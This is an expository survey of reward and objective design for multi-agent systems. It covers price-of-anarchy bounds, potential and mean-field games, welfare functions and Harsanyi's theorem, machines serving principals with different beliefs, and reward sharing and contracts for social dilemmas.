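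The best-known bound for rewards is a theorem that Adrian Vetta published in 2002. As restated in *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups* (2016), every equilibrium reaches at least half of the highest possible value of the common function, G, if the game meets four conditions. G must never fall when an agent joins, and an agent must add less to G the more others are present, a property called submodularity. Each agent's reward must be at least what it adds to G, and the rewards together must not exceed G.

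Sensors with difference rewards meet these conditions. Suppose spot 1 is worth 10 and spot 2 is worth 9. Sensor A can cover either spot, while B can only cover spot 1 or switch off. If A covers spot 1 and B is off, A earns 10 and would earn 9 at spot 2. B earns 0 and would still earn 0 at spot 1, because A already covers it. Neither can gain by changing its choice alone, so this is an equilibrium, with a G of 10. The highest possible G is 19, reached when A covers spot 2 and B covers spot 1.

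1. Leave the sensors where they are and add a copy of each one where the best plan would put it. A's copy adds 9 and B's adds 0, for a total of 19. The total can never be below the best G, since the copies alone achieve that.
2. A copy adds no more than the real sensor would by moving to the same place, because more sensors are already present when the copy arrives.
3. What the real sensor would add is at most the reward it would get there. At an equilibrium, that is at most the reward it gets now.
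4. The copies therefore add at most the sum of the current rewards, which is at most the current G. The best G is at most 10 + 10 = 20, or twice the equilibrium's G.

If each agent is guaranteed only a fraction γ of what it adds, the same reasoning guarantees at least γ/(γ + 1) of the best G, or a third when γ = 1/2, as *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* reports. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) applies Vetta's theorem to a model of competing AI tools and so shows that the model's equilibria reach at least half of the best social welfare.

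Making agents care about the group does not improve this guarantee. If both sensors received G itself, they would still be stuck at 10, because neither can raise G by switching alone. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) proves that the bound stays at one half however altruistic the agents are. The benefit of a moderate α in the housing model therefore does not extend to every game.

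Other rewards can do better. Suppose the two sensors split a spot's value equally if both cover it, as Shapley values do. B then joins A at spot 1 for a reward of 5, A moves to spot 2 for a reward of 9, and G reaches 19. With two sensors, this rule guarantees two thirds of the best G. But it can stop the best joint action from being an equilibrium, as in the earlier example where Shapley values kept two sensors at the same spot. *Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* (2017) studies this trade-off between the worst and the best equilibrium.

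Designers can search for the rule with the best guarantee. *Optimal Price of Anarchy in Cost-Sharing Games* (2019) reports that, in one set of cost-sharing problems, the optimal rule's guarantee was 1.17 times as good as that of Shapley values and 1.45 times as good as that of marginal contributions. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) explains that any rule that bases an agent's reward on how many others chose the same resource creates a congestion game, so an equilibrium always exists.

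These results assume that every agent can see what all the others are doing. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (Singh and Brown, 2026) examines what happens when some cannot. For covering problems like the one with the sensors, the best possible rule guarantees 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the highest G if every agent sees all the others. If even one agent cannot see one other agent, no rule can guarantee more than half. Difference rewards still guarantee half as long as at least one agent in every pair sees the other. If three of ten agents see nobody else and the other seven see everyone, the best possible guarantee is a quarter, which difference rewards also provide.

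Singh and Brown found the opposite for tasks on which agents help one another, where each additional agent adds at least as much value as the one before. For these tasks, the best guarantee does not depend on which agents can see which others, and agents can achieve it by ignoring one another. But the guarantee may be weak. If a task's value grows with the square of the number of agents on it, five agents are guaranteed only a fifth of the best possible G.

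When agents bear costs for taking part, a designer also has to pay them enough to participate. *Compensation Design* (2026) shows that paying agents in proportion to their marginal contributions creates an ordinal potential game for submodular tasks, with a guarantee close to one half.

Some of these bounds hold even if agents never reach an equilibrium. A no-regret learner is an agent whose average reward ends up at least as high as its best fixed action would have earned. Garrido-Merchán explains that the 4/3 bound also applies to the average performance of no-regret learners over time, because its proof compares the current joint action with the best one, one agent at a time.

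### Markov potential games

A Markov potential game is a Markov game that has a function Φ of the state and the joint policy. When one agent alone changes its policy, its expected return from each state changes by exactly as much as Φ does. If each agent adjusts its own policy to raise its own return, the agents converge to a Nash equilibrium in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. Garrido-Merchán considers Markov potential games the largest known class of Markov games with conflicting interests that has a guarantee this strong. For Markov games in general, *Dynamics and Convergences for Markov Coevolutionary Opinion Formation Games* (2026) cites convergence only to correlated equilibria, a looser kind of equilibrium where agents may coordinate through shared random signals.

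A common reward always gives a Markov potential game. Garrido-Merchán also lists as Markov potential games those in which each agent receives a shared reward plus a private term that depends only on the state and its own action. This condition is sufficient if the agents' actions do not affect the state, but it can fail if they do. Suppose two agents each choose heads or tails, and the next state records both choices. In that state, agent 1 wins a point from agent 2 if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. The private terms depend only on the state, as required, but one agent can always gain by changing its choice, so no potential exists.

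Many games have only an approximate potential. In a Markov α-potential game, the change in an agent's return and the change in Φ may differ by up to α. Here α measures error, not altruism. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) presents algorithms for agents that learn without central control in such games, including congestion games that unfold over time.

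### Very large populations

For systems with thousands of agents, researchers often use mean-field models, which assume that the agents are interchangeable and that each responds only to how the population is distributed over states. In a mean-field game, each agent maximises its own return given that distribution, and an equilibrium is a policy that is best for each agent when everyone uses it. In mean-field control, a planner chooses one policy for everyone to maximise the population's average return, which serves as G.

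On Pigou's roads, the mean-field game ends with everyone on the variable road and an average time of 1 hour, while mean-field control sends half the drivers down each road, for an average of 0.75 hours. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the planner's solution a cooperative equilibrium, but the even split is not a Nash equilibrium, because a driver who spends 1 hour on the fixed road could switch to the variable road, which takes half an hour.

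Like the toll, the planner's calculation includes an extra term for the harm that one more agent in a state does to those already there. In a simulation from *Neural Parameter Calibration for Finite-State Mean Field Games* (2026), the planner spread out a crowded population sooner than selfish agents did.

Some recent models combine the game and control problems. *Extended Mean Field Control Games with Moment Interactions* (2026) uses a weight λ that runs from 0 for a pure game to 1 for pure control. In one example, the pure game's cost was about 8% higher than that of the planner's solution, and behaviour moved steadily towards that solution as λ rose to 1. The housing model reached its best outcome at a much lower weight. *Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level* (2026) addresses the reverse problem of inferring how altruistic a population's members are from their behaviour.

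The game's equilibrium can also match the planner's solution. *Propagation of carbon price shocks through the value chain* (2025) models firms that trade at market prices and finds that their selfish equilibrium is the allocation a planner would choose to maximise the economy's total surplus. When the two differ, incentives can lead selfish agents to the planner's solution, and *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games* (2025) describes research on such incentives.

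To solve a mean-field game, researchers usually train one policy against a fixed population distribution, simulate the whole population under that policy, and repeat with the resulting distribution. This process can cycle without converging, so they often average the distributions from successive rounds. The computation does not grow with the number of agents, n, but the solution is only approximate when n is finite. The most an agent could gain by deviating shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Ignoring a constant that depends on the problem, that is 0.32 for 10 agents, 0.1 for 100 and 0.01 for 10,000. Most multi-agent benchmarks have between 2 and 25 agents, and Garrido-Merchán concludes that the guarantee is worthless at that size.

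## Combining agents' different goals into one objective

A company that owns a fleet of robots can choose a G such as pick rate. If two companies share the fleet and each wants its own orders handled first, someone has to build G from their separate goals. The usual tool is a welfare function, which turns the agents' utilities into one number:

G = f(u₁, …, uₙ).

Here uᵢ measures how good an outcome is for agent i, or for the person or company it represents. Hao and colleagues describe a weighted sum as a common choice for cooperative teams of language models, but designers who care about fairness or risk may need another function.

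The outcome that maximises a good welfare function should at least be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no available alternative is better for at least one agent and worse for none. This requirement does little to ensure fairness. Moulin (2002), in *Cardinal Welfarism*, points out that giving everything to one agent usually satisfies it. If all agents share one reward, there is nothing to combine, and Garrido-Merchán notes that maximising welfare then means maximising that reward.

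### The sum, the product and the minimum

Economists mainly use three welfare functions: the sum of the utilities, their product (named after the game theorist John Nash) and their minimum. The product requires non-negative utilities. The table shows how three options score for two agents.

| Option | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
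| B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 12 | 32 | 4 |

Maximizing the sum selects A, maximizing the product selects C, and maximizing the minimum selects B. The sum depends only on total utility, not on who receives it. Moving from C to A raises the sum because agent 1 gains four units while agent 2 loses three of its four. The minimum depends only on the worst-off agent's utility, so moving from C to B raises it by one even though agent 1 loses three units. Maximizing the product protects every agent from ending up with almost nothing, because the product is zero if any utility is zero. The product also depends on proportional changes, and it is lower in A than in C because agent 1's utility grows by only half while agent 2's falls to a quarter.

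If the collective objective is the minimum of the agents' scores, (5, 5) and (5, 9) are equally good, although the second is better for one agent and worse for neither. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off agents, then the third-worst-off, and so on.

Moulin compares the rules using a radio with five stations, shared by ten people. Each person likes exactly one station, and their utility is the share of time it plays. Six people like the first station, and one likes each of the others. Maximizing the sum of utilities means playing the first station all the time, for a total utility of 6. Maximizing the minimum utility gives each station a fifth of the time, for a total of 2. Maximizing the product gives the first station 60% of the time and the others 10% each, for a total of 4.

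Moulin finds maximizing the product of utilities the most sensible rule for musical tastes, but not for every problem of this form. A rescuer who can help only one of five sinking boats should go to the fullest one, which maximizes the sum of utilities. If the stations instead carry news from five different home towns, equal time for each station seems right. The best rule therefore depends on what the utilities measure.

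Designers can also choose a rule between these three. The α-fair welfare function is

G = Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α),

with Σ ln uᵢ in its place at α = 1. It equals the sum at α = 0, ranks options as the product does at α = 1 and approaches the minimum as α grows. In the example it picks A if α is below about 0.2, C if α is between about 0.2 and 3.25, and B if α is higher.

Moulin derives this family from three requirements on a continuous welfare function that treats all agents alike and rises with each one's utility. The function's ranking of two options must not depend on the utility level of any agent who is equally well off under both. Multiplying every agent's utility by the same positive number must not change the ranking. Moving two agents' utilities closer together without changing their total must never lower welfare.

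### Comparing utilities between agents

The example assumes that one unit of utility means the same for both agents. In reinforcement learning, multiplying an agent's reward by four does not change which policy is best for that agent, so we can't tell from its preferences alone which scale is right. But if we multiply agent 2's utilities by four, the options become (12, 4), (5, 20) and (8, 16). The sums are then 16, 25 and 24, the minimums are 4, 5 and 8, and the products are 48, 100 and 128. The table also shows the results of adding 10 to agent 2's utilities instead.

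| Rule | Original numbers | Agent 2's utilities times 4 | Agent 2's utilities plus 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A | B | A |
| Product | C | C | A |
| Minimum | B | C | A |

Changing the units or zero point of an agent's utility scale does not affect which options that agent prefers, but it can affect which option a collective objective ranks highest. Ranking options by the sum of utilities depends on the agents' relative units, because the sum trades one agent's gains against another's, but not on where each agent's scale starts. Ranking by the minimum depends on how the agents' utility levels compare, because finding it means identifying the worst-off agent. Ranking by the product does not depend on units, but it requires a meaningful zero for each agent, such as the outcome if negotiations fail.

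The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains why designers cannot avoid this problem with a cleverer formula. Suppose that nobody can compare the agents' levels, units or zeros, and that there are at least three options. Then no rule can do all of the following:

1. Produce a complete and consistent ranking for any set of utilities.
2. Rank one option above another if every agent prefers it.
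3. Rank two options using only the agents' utilities for those two.
4. Avoid making one agent a dictator.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining agents' rankings of three or more options can meet a few basic conditions, such as respecting unanimous preferences and not letting one agent dictate the outcome. Amartya Sen extended this result to agents whose utilities also measure how much they prefer one option to another, as long as those utilities can't be compared between agents. If only the zero points of their utilities can be compared, a rule can meet the conditions. For example, it could rank options by how many agents fall below zero and let one fixed agent break ties.

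Some problems have a common scale for measuring agents' utilities. Moulin's example is choosing a site for a public facility, where each person's distance from the site is an objective measure. Two companies that share a fleet could similarly measure utility in hours of delay, though an hour may matter more to one of them.

An agent can also exploit the choice of scale. If agent 2 reports four times its true utilities, the sum picks B, its favourite option. Under the minimum, it does better by understating its utilities. Multiplying its utilities by a positive constant does not change which option has the highest product, but an agent can still misreport its zero point. If agent 2 claims to need 3 units to break even, its reported utilities fall to −2, 2 and 1. Option A drops out because it leaves agent 2 below zero, and B beats C with a product of 5 × 2 = 10 against 8 × 1 = 8.

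### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for the weighted sum that relies on choices between lotteries. A lottery here is any option that leads to several outcomes with known probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out the theorem, which has three explicit premises and a fourth that is built into the lotteries:

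1. Each agent ranks lotteries by its expected utility.
2. The observer who sets the collective objective ranks lotteries by the expected value of G.
3. If every agent is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. If at least one agent prefers the first lottery and none prefers the second, the observer prefers the first.
4. Everyone uses the same probabilities.

It follows that

G = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

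where every weight aᵢ is positive and b is a constant. The third premise makes G depend only on the agents' expected utilities. By the second, G for a fifty-fifty lottery must lie exactly halfway between its values for the two outcomes. A weighted sum has this property, but the product and the minimum do not.

Suppose a coin toss gives two agents utilities of either (10, 0) or (0, 10), while a safe option gives them (4, 4). Both agents prefer the coin toss, which gives each an expected utility of 5. An observer who maximises the expected product of their utilities scores the coin toss at 0 and the safe option at 16, and so chooses the option neither agent prefers. If the observer instead multiplies the expected utilities, the coin toss scores 25 and is chosen, but each of its possible outcomes still scores 0, which violates the second premise.

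*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that G is still close to a weighted sum if an observer departs only slightly from the agents' unanimous preferences.

### Objections and replies

The theorem does not determine the weights. In the example with options A, B and C, let w be agent 1's weight and 1 − w agent 2's. The weighted sum is highest for B if w is below 1/4, for C if w is between 1/4 and 3/7, and for A if w is above 3/7, so Harsanyi's premises allow any of the three. The weights also depend on the units of the agents' utilities, since multiplying u₂ by four and dividing a₂ by four leaves G the same. Even with fixed units, the weights may not be unique, because if two agents have identical utilities, only the sum of their weights matters. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018) gives a condition that removes this ambiguity: for every agent, there must be two lotteries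 between which that agent has a preference and all the others are indifferent.

Harsanyi later proposed choosing units of utility that make all the weights equal, but Mongin and Pivato object that nothing in the theorem justifies those units. In a separate argument, Harsanyi imagined an observer with an equal chance of becoming any member of society, who would want to maximise average utility. This explains why the weights should be equal, but it still requires a common unit. The philosopher John Rawls rejected using probabilities when people don't know which member of society they will be, and argued for protecting the worst-off.

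Another reply is to rescale each agent's utilities so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. In the example, the sums are then 1 for A, 1 for B and 1.18 for C. This needs no outside measure, but the result then depends on which options are listed. Adding an option D worth (5, −20), which nobody would choose, stretches agent 2's scale and changes the winner from C to A.

Sen's separate objection is that Harsanyi's utilities may not measure welfare at all. They describe choices between lotteries, so they also reflect attitudes to risk. Someone who prefers a sure $500 to a coin toss for $1,000 may simply dislike gambling. Critics concluded from this that utilitarianism does not follow from Harsanyi's theorem, as Greaves (2017) describes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*.

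Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, offer a formal reply. They start with an observer who already ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, and assume that this ranking can extend to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. They prove that the welfare numbers must then match the utilities that describe choices between lotteries, except for their zero and unit. The weights can still be unequal. The objection also matters less to a designer who only wants G to reflect what people choose.

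Another objection is that the sum ignores how utility is distributed. In an example from the economist Peter Diamond, one of two agents will receive a prize worth 1. The expected sum is 1 whether the prize is decided by a coin toss or given to agent 1, but Diamond argued that the coin toss is better because it gives agent 2 a fair chance. He therefore rejected the second premise, which requires the observer to maximise an expected value. Harsanyi replied that the observer should meet the same standards of rationality as anyone else, and Sen answered that those standards were the point in dispute.

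The sum of people's utilities depends on how goods are distributed. If half a cake is worth 20 to each of two people and a whole cake is worth 30 to either, splitting the cake gives a total of 40, while giving it all to one person gives 30. Under this objective, two distributions rank equally only when their total utility is the same.

The most problematic assumption in Harsanyi's theorem is that the agents share the same beliefs. Mongin and Pivato report a proof that if two agents differ in both their utilities and their probabilities, but rank at least one pair of options the same way, the theorem's other premises contradict one another. An observer who maximises an expected value must then sometimes go against the agents' unanimous preferences.

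### Principals with different beliefs

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, asked how a machine should act for several principals (the people or organisations it serves) who disagree about the facts. They proved that a Pareto-optimal policy gives more priority over time to the principal whose beliefs better predicted what the machine observed. Critch (2017) had derived the same result earlier in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*.

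Suppose the principals choose a policy in advance, and the policy picks an action for each possible observation o. If the machine can also choose at random between policies at the start, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, with each expectation based on that principal's own beliefs. For two principals, the sum is

Σ [ w₁P₁(o)u₁ + w₂P₂(o)u₂ ],

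where the sum runs over observations and Pᵢ(o) is the probability that principal i gave to o. The policy can choose a separate action for each observation, so it maximises each bracket separately. After the machine sees o, principal i's weight is therefore proportional to wᵢPᵢ(o). Over many steps, Pᵢ becomes the probability that principal i gave to everything observed so far, given the machine's actions. If the principals have the same beliefs, the weights never change and the result is Harsanyi's formula.

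In Critch and Russell's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. The robot starts by giving their values equal weight. If it sees a red cake, the weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3. The robot therefore gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Before the color is known, each expects a value of 27 from this policy, compared with 20 from an even split. No policy with fixed weights gives both of them 27.

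The policy works like a bet between Alice and Bob, although neither cares about the colour of the tickets. A smaller disagreement leads to a smaller bet. Suppose instead that the robot draws two tickets before dividing the cake, and that Alice thinks each ticket is red with probability 0.6 while Bob thinks the probability is 0.4. The robot gives someone the whole cake only if that person's weight is above 2/3.

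| Tickets | Alice's probability | Bob's probability | Alice's weight | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both red | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.69 | All to Alice |
| One of each | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.50 | Half each |
| Both green | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.31 | All to Bob |

Alice and Bob each expect 0.36 × 30 + 0.48 × 20 = 20.4. The shift in priority can become extreme over a longer period. After ten red tickets in a row, Alice's weight would be 98%.

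### Should the principals accept?

Each principal expects to gain from this kind of policy, which could make them more willing to share a machine. Critch and Russell hope that shared ownership will look better to rival nations than a race to build separate AI systems.

But Alice and Bob cannot both be right about the cake. The bet produces a total utility of 30 whatever the cake's colour, while an even split produces 40. If red and green are in fact equally likely, each of them gets 15 on average from the bet and 20 from the split. Mongin and Pivato call it spurious unanimity when people agree on a choice only because their disagreements cancel out.

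Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that such agreement deserves less respect than agreement based on different tastes, because tastes cannot be wrong. They would count a change as an improvement only if a single set of beliefs could justify it for everyone. The cake bet fails this test because Alice would gain only if the probability of red were above 2/3, and Bob only if it were below 1/3. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, in *Pareto efficiency with different beliefs*, instead require everyone to prefer the change under each person's beliefs. The bet fails this test too, because under Alice's beliefs Bob can expect only 3.

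The principals should at least share their evidence before they bet. Mongin and Pivato describe two people who both start by assigning probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49 to three possible states of the world. One learns that the third state is false and becomes 96% sure of the first. The other learns that the first is false and becomes 96% sure of the third. They might then gladly bet against each other, but if they shared what they had learned, they would know that the second state is true.

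Critch and Russell's theorem assumes that the principals already know one another's beliefs and still disagree. Even then, a principal should consider that it will permanently lose all its priority if something happens to which it gave zero probability. A principal that loses the bet may also want to abandon the agreement. A safer arrangement would keep the weights fixed and have the machine use one agreed set of probabilities. With a probability of 0.5 for red and equal weights, the machine would split the cake, though both principals would expect less from this than from the bet.

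### Training agents for fairness

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the utilities are usually the agents' expected returns. Designers have to decide whether to apply a fairness rule to these averages or to the results of each run. Mongin and Pivato give an example in which a coin toss decides which of two agents does better. Under one policy the agents get 9 and 81, and under the other they get 25 and 64. Each agent averages 45 under the first policy and 44.5 under the second. But the sum of the square roots of their utilities, a rule that favours equality, is 12 under the first policy and 13 under the second, whichever way the coin lands. Applying this rule to each run would therefore select the second policy, even though both agents prefer the first. Applying it to the averages would select the first.

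*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines fairness in terms of agents' expected returns. It describes the minimum, the product and the generalised Gini function, which sorts the returns from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, options A, B and C from the earlier example score 4.3, 5 and 5.2 on the Gini function.

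Xu and Lemlouma (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the α-fair function. Its slope with respect to an agent's return u is u^(−α), so at α = 1 an extra point for an agent with a return of 2 counts four times as much as one for an agent with a return of 8. They tested the method on the social dilemmas CleanUp, where agents have to spend time cleaning a river so that apples will grow for everyone, and CommonHarvest, where apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many.

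Fairness can reduce the total reward. In the small example, maximizing the product gives a total 8% below the best, and maximizing the minimum gives one 23% below. Xu and Lemlouma, however, report a higher total with their fairness objective than with the standard versions of the same algorithms. No policy can beat the highest possible total, so the standard agents must have fallen short of it. The fairness objective led to better learning in these games, without any loss of efficiency.

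Researchers have also used the product for bandit problems, in which agents repeatedly choose among options with unknown average rewards. *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) uses it to avoid assignments that leave someone with almost nothing, such as a driver without passengers. The product's advantage over the sum and the minimum is that the best choice stays the same even if each agent's utility is multiplied by a different constant. One of the paper's reasons for using the product is the weaker property that the best choice stays the same if everyone's utility is multiplied by the same constant, which is also true of the sum and the minimum. In *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026), each option yields several kinds of reward, which agents value differently, and the group learns how often to choose each option to maximise the product.

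### Language-model agents

Welfare functions can also help evaluate negotiations. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) calculates the agreements a central planner would choose to maximise the sum or the product of the parties' payoffs. Comparing these with the agreement that self-interested negotiators reach turn by turn shows how much value the negotiators failed to capture. The calculation for the product uses logarithms, so it keeps every payoff slightly above zero, where the logarithm is defined.

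Hao and colleagues model language-model agents with mixed motives by giving each one the utility

αᵢ × (its own payoff) + (1 − αᵢ) × (the team's payoff),

where αᵢ measures self-interest. This formula leaves open how to calculate the team's payoff when members want different things, so the designer still has to choose a welfare function. The survey also describes an auction in which language models bid to influence a piece of generated text, with rules that make it worthwhile for them to bid truthfully.

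## When an agent gains by acting against the collective objective

Even when every agent accepts the same collective objective G, an agent may get more reward by lowering G. Better learning and coordination don't solve this, because the agent is right about what benefits it. Remedies have to change what agents gain from their actions, either by mixing the group's reward into each agent's own or by having agents transfer reward to one another.

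### Social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, each agent can gain by harming the group, but all the agents would be better off if nobody did. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, define a strict social dilemma by three conditions, taking G to be the sum of the agents' rewards:

1. Whatever the others do, G is higher if an agent cooperates than if it defects.
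2. Whatever the others do, an agent's own reward is higher if it defects.
3. Every agent prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

The prisoner's dilemma meets all three conditions.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents may know the best joint action and agree to take it, but each still gains by breaking the agreement. This problem is different from failed coordination. In the climbing game, two agents may never find the best joint action, but once they do, neither gains by changing its own action.

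The line between the two problems depends on the definition. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Willis and colleagues call this a partial social dilemma, because if one hunter goes after a hare, the other does better by doing the same. But neither hunter gains by abandoning a joint hunt, so the game is closer to the climbing game than to the prisoner's dilemma.

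### Mixing own and group rewards

A designer can make cooperation pay by giving agent i the reward

(1 − w)rᵢ + w r̄,

where rᵢ is the agent's own reward, r̄ is the average over all n agents, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. At w = 0 the agent is selfish. At w = 1 every agent receives G/n, which is a common reward.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains 1 and its partner loses 2, so the average falls by 1/2. Defecting therefore changes the agent's mixed reward by

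(1 − w) × 1 − w × 1/2 = 1 − 3w/2.

This is negative if w is above 2/3, so cooperation is the better choice whatever the partner does. At w = 2/3, the agent's own reward has a total weight of 2/3 (1/3 directly and 1/3 through the average), and the partner's reward has a weight of 1/3. The incentives are the same as if each agent gave one third of its reward to the other. In the housing model, α would be 1/2, because the partner's reward counts half as much as the agent's own.

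Larger groups usually need a larger w, because the average spreads the harm over more agents. If defecting gains the agent g and costs the others L in total, the average falls by (L − g)/n, and cooperation is the better choice if

w > ng / (ng + L − g).

In the warehouse example with 24 workers, picker A gained 0.09 from its detour, and the other workers lost 0.33. The detour stops being worthwhile for picker A only if w is above 0.9.

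Mixing works only if someone can change every agent's reward, as a company can when it trains the whole team. The mixed reward must also include the agents' costs. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Yu and Pant, 2026) cites a result by the economist Bengt Holmström that self-interested team members shirk if they share the output equally but each bears the cost of their own effort. Suppose each of four agents can spend 1 to produce 2 for the team. An agent that does so gets back only 0.5, so it loses 0.5 while the team gains 1.

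### The least transfer that resolves a dilemma

Agents with different owners can agree to pass on part of their rewards. Willis and colleagues ask how large a share each agent can keep if cooperation is to be the better choice for everyone. The largest share is 2/3 in the prisoner's dilemma above and 3/4 in their own version, because cooperation there gives the partner 3 instead of 2.

The answer also depends on who helps whom. Suppose an agent gives up 1 by cooperating, and this adds a total of 3 to the others' rewards. If agents divide what they pass on equally among all the others, each can keep at most 3/(n + 2) of its reward, which is 3/5 for three agents and 1/4 for ten. But if the agents form a ring and each one's cooperation helps only the next, each can give a quarter of its reward to the agent that helps it and keep the rest, however large the ring is.

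Such agreements require a currency that all agents value equally and a way to make the agreement binding. Willis and colleagues suggest legal contracts, blockchain programs that pay out automatically, or having agents submit programs that can inspect one another's code. The transfers depend only on rewards, so nobody has to observe individual actions.

In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated the share by experiment for more complex environments. They first trained selfish agents, then continued training in steps, with each agent keeping a smaller share at each step. Two of the environments were versions of the apple-harvesting and river-cleaning games described earlier, with seven agents each. The table shows the average total reward over five training runs.

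| Share each agent kept | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

The researchers looked for the largest share at which the total was not statistically worse than the best. They estimated it at 0.29 to 0.33 in Commons Harvest and 0.25 to 0.29 in Clean Up, or a w of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. In one Clean Up run, an agent cleaned full-time, ate no apples, and got all its reward from its share of the others' rewards. New agents trained at the estimated share also did better than agents with a common reward. The researchers suggest that an agent learns more easily which of its actions helped when it keeps more of its own reward.

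A third environment, in which agents ate mushrooms that benefited either themselves or everyone, turned out not to be a social dilemma. Eating the mushrooms that helped everyone was also best for a selfish agent, because it made more of them grow, and the agent benefited when others ate them later. Agents trained from scratch in the full group missed this delayed benefit and ate the mushrooms that helped only themselves. Sharing rewards did not help, because the agents already had an incentive to cooperate but failed to learn from it.

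### OpenAI Five's team spirit

OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, is a well-known example of the use of mixed rewards. It controlled a team of five heroes, each with its own copy of the same neural network. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), each hero's reward was the mixture above, where w was called "team spirit".

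OpenAI wanted the team to win, which was a reason to use a weight of 1. But at that weight, a hero also received rewards for its teammates' good actions, which made basic fighting skills harder to learn. In one version, OpenAI raised the weight from 0.2 at the start of training to 0.97 at the end.

A separate test compared fixed weights, using a skill scale where random play scored 0 and the version that beat the champions scored 254. A weight of 0 gave the fastest learning up to a score of about 125, and a weight of 0.5 was fastest at scores of 150 and 175. The researchers expected a weight of 1 to be best later in training, but the test covered only the early part.

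### Binding contracts

A contract can attach payments to the harmful action instead of taking a share of every reward. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one learning agent can propose a contract before play begins. The contract sets payments between agents based on the state and their actions. If every agent accepts, the payments apply throughout the game. Otherwise, the original rewards stay in place. The payments always sum to zero, so the contract needs no outside subsidy, a condition that Hao and colleagues call budget balance.

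In the prisoner's dilemma, Christoffersen and colleagues use a contract under which a defector pays 1.5 to the other agent. If both defect, the payments cancel. Applied to the payoffs used here, the contract gives these rewards:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| A defects | 2.5, 2.5 | 2, 2 |

Each agent now earns 0.5 more by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 would also make cooperation the better choice. Selfish agents have a reason to sign the contract, because without it both would defect and get 2 each instead of 3. Voluntary gifts do not have this effect, because an agent that has already benefited from cooperation gains nothing by giving its reward away.

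Christoffersen and colleagues proved that contracts can lead selfish agents to the highest possible total reward in any Markov game where agents see the full state. The result applies to every subgame-perfect equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent can gain by deviating in any state, including states the agents never reach. This definition excludes equilibria that rely on empty threats. The theorem also requires a wide enough choice of contracts and a single agent to propose them.

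The proof relies on the proposer's self-interest. The proposer only has to leave the others as well off as they would be without a contract and can keep the rest, so it gains most by making the total as large as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, A could add a signing fee of 1 for B to pay. A would then get 4 and B would get 2, the same as without a contract. Limiting the payments can make the division fairer but may lower the total. If several agents can make proposals, the guarantee fails, because an agent may act badly at first to strengthen its bargaining position.

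The researchers tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents.

| Game | Problem | Payment under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Agents defect | A defector pays the others |
| Public goods | Agents invest too little | An agent pays the others for each unit it holds back |
| Harvest | Agents eat apples where few remain to regrow | The eater pays the others |
| Cleanup | Nobody cleans the river | The others pay for each piece of waste an agent removes |
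| Emergency Merge | Cars delay an ambulance | The ambulance pays cars that stay behind it |

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the highest total reward for all three group sizes, while selfish agents and agents that could only make gifts did much worse. Harvest and Cleanup were harder, because an agent cannot judge a contract until it knows how everyone will behave under it. The researchers therefore developed MOCA, a training method in which agents play under randomly chosen contracts for the first nine tenths of training. The agents then keep that behaviour fixed and learn which contracts to propose and accept.

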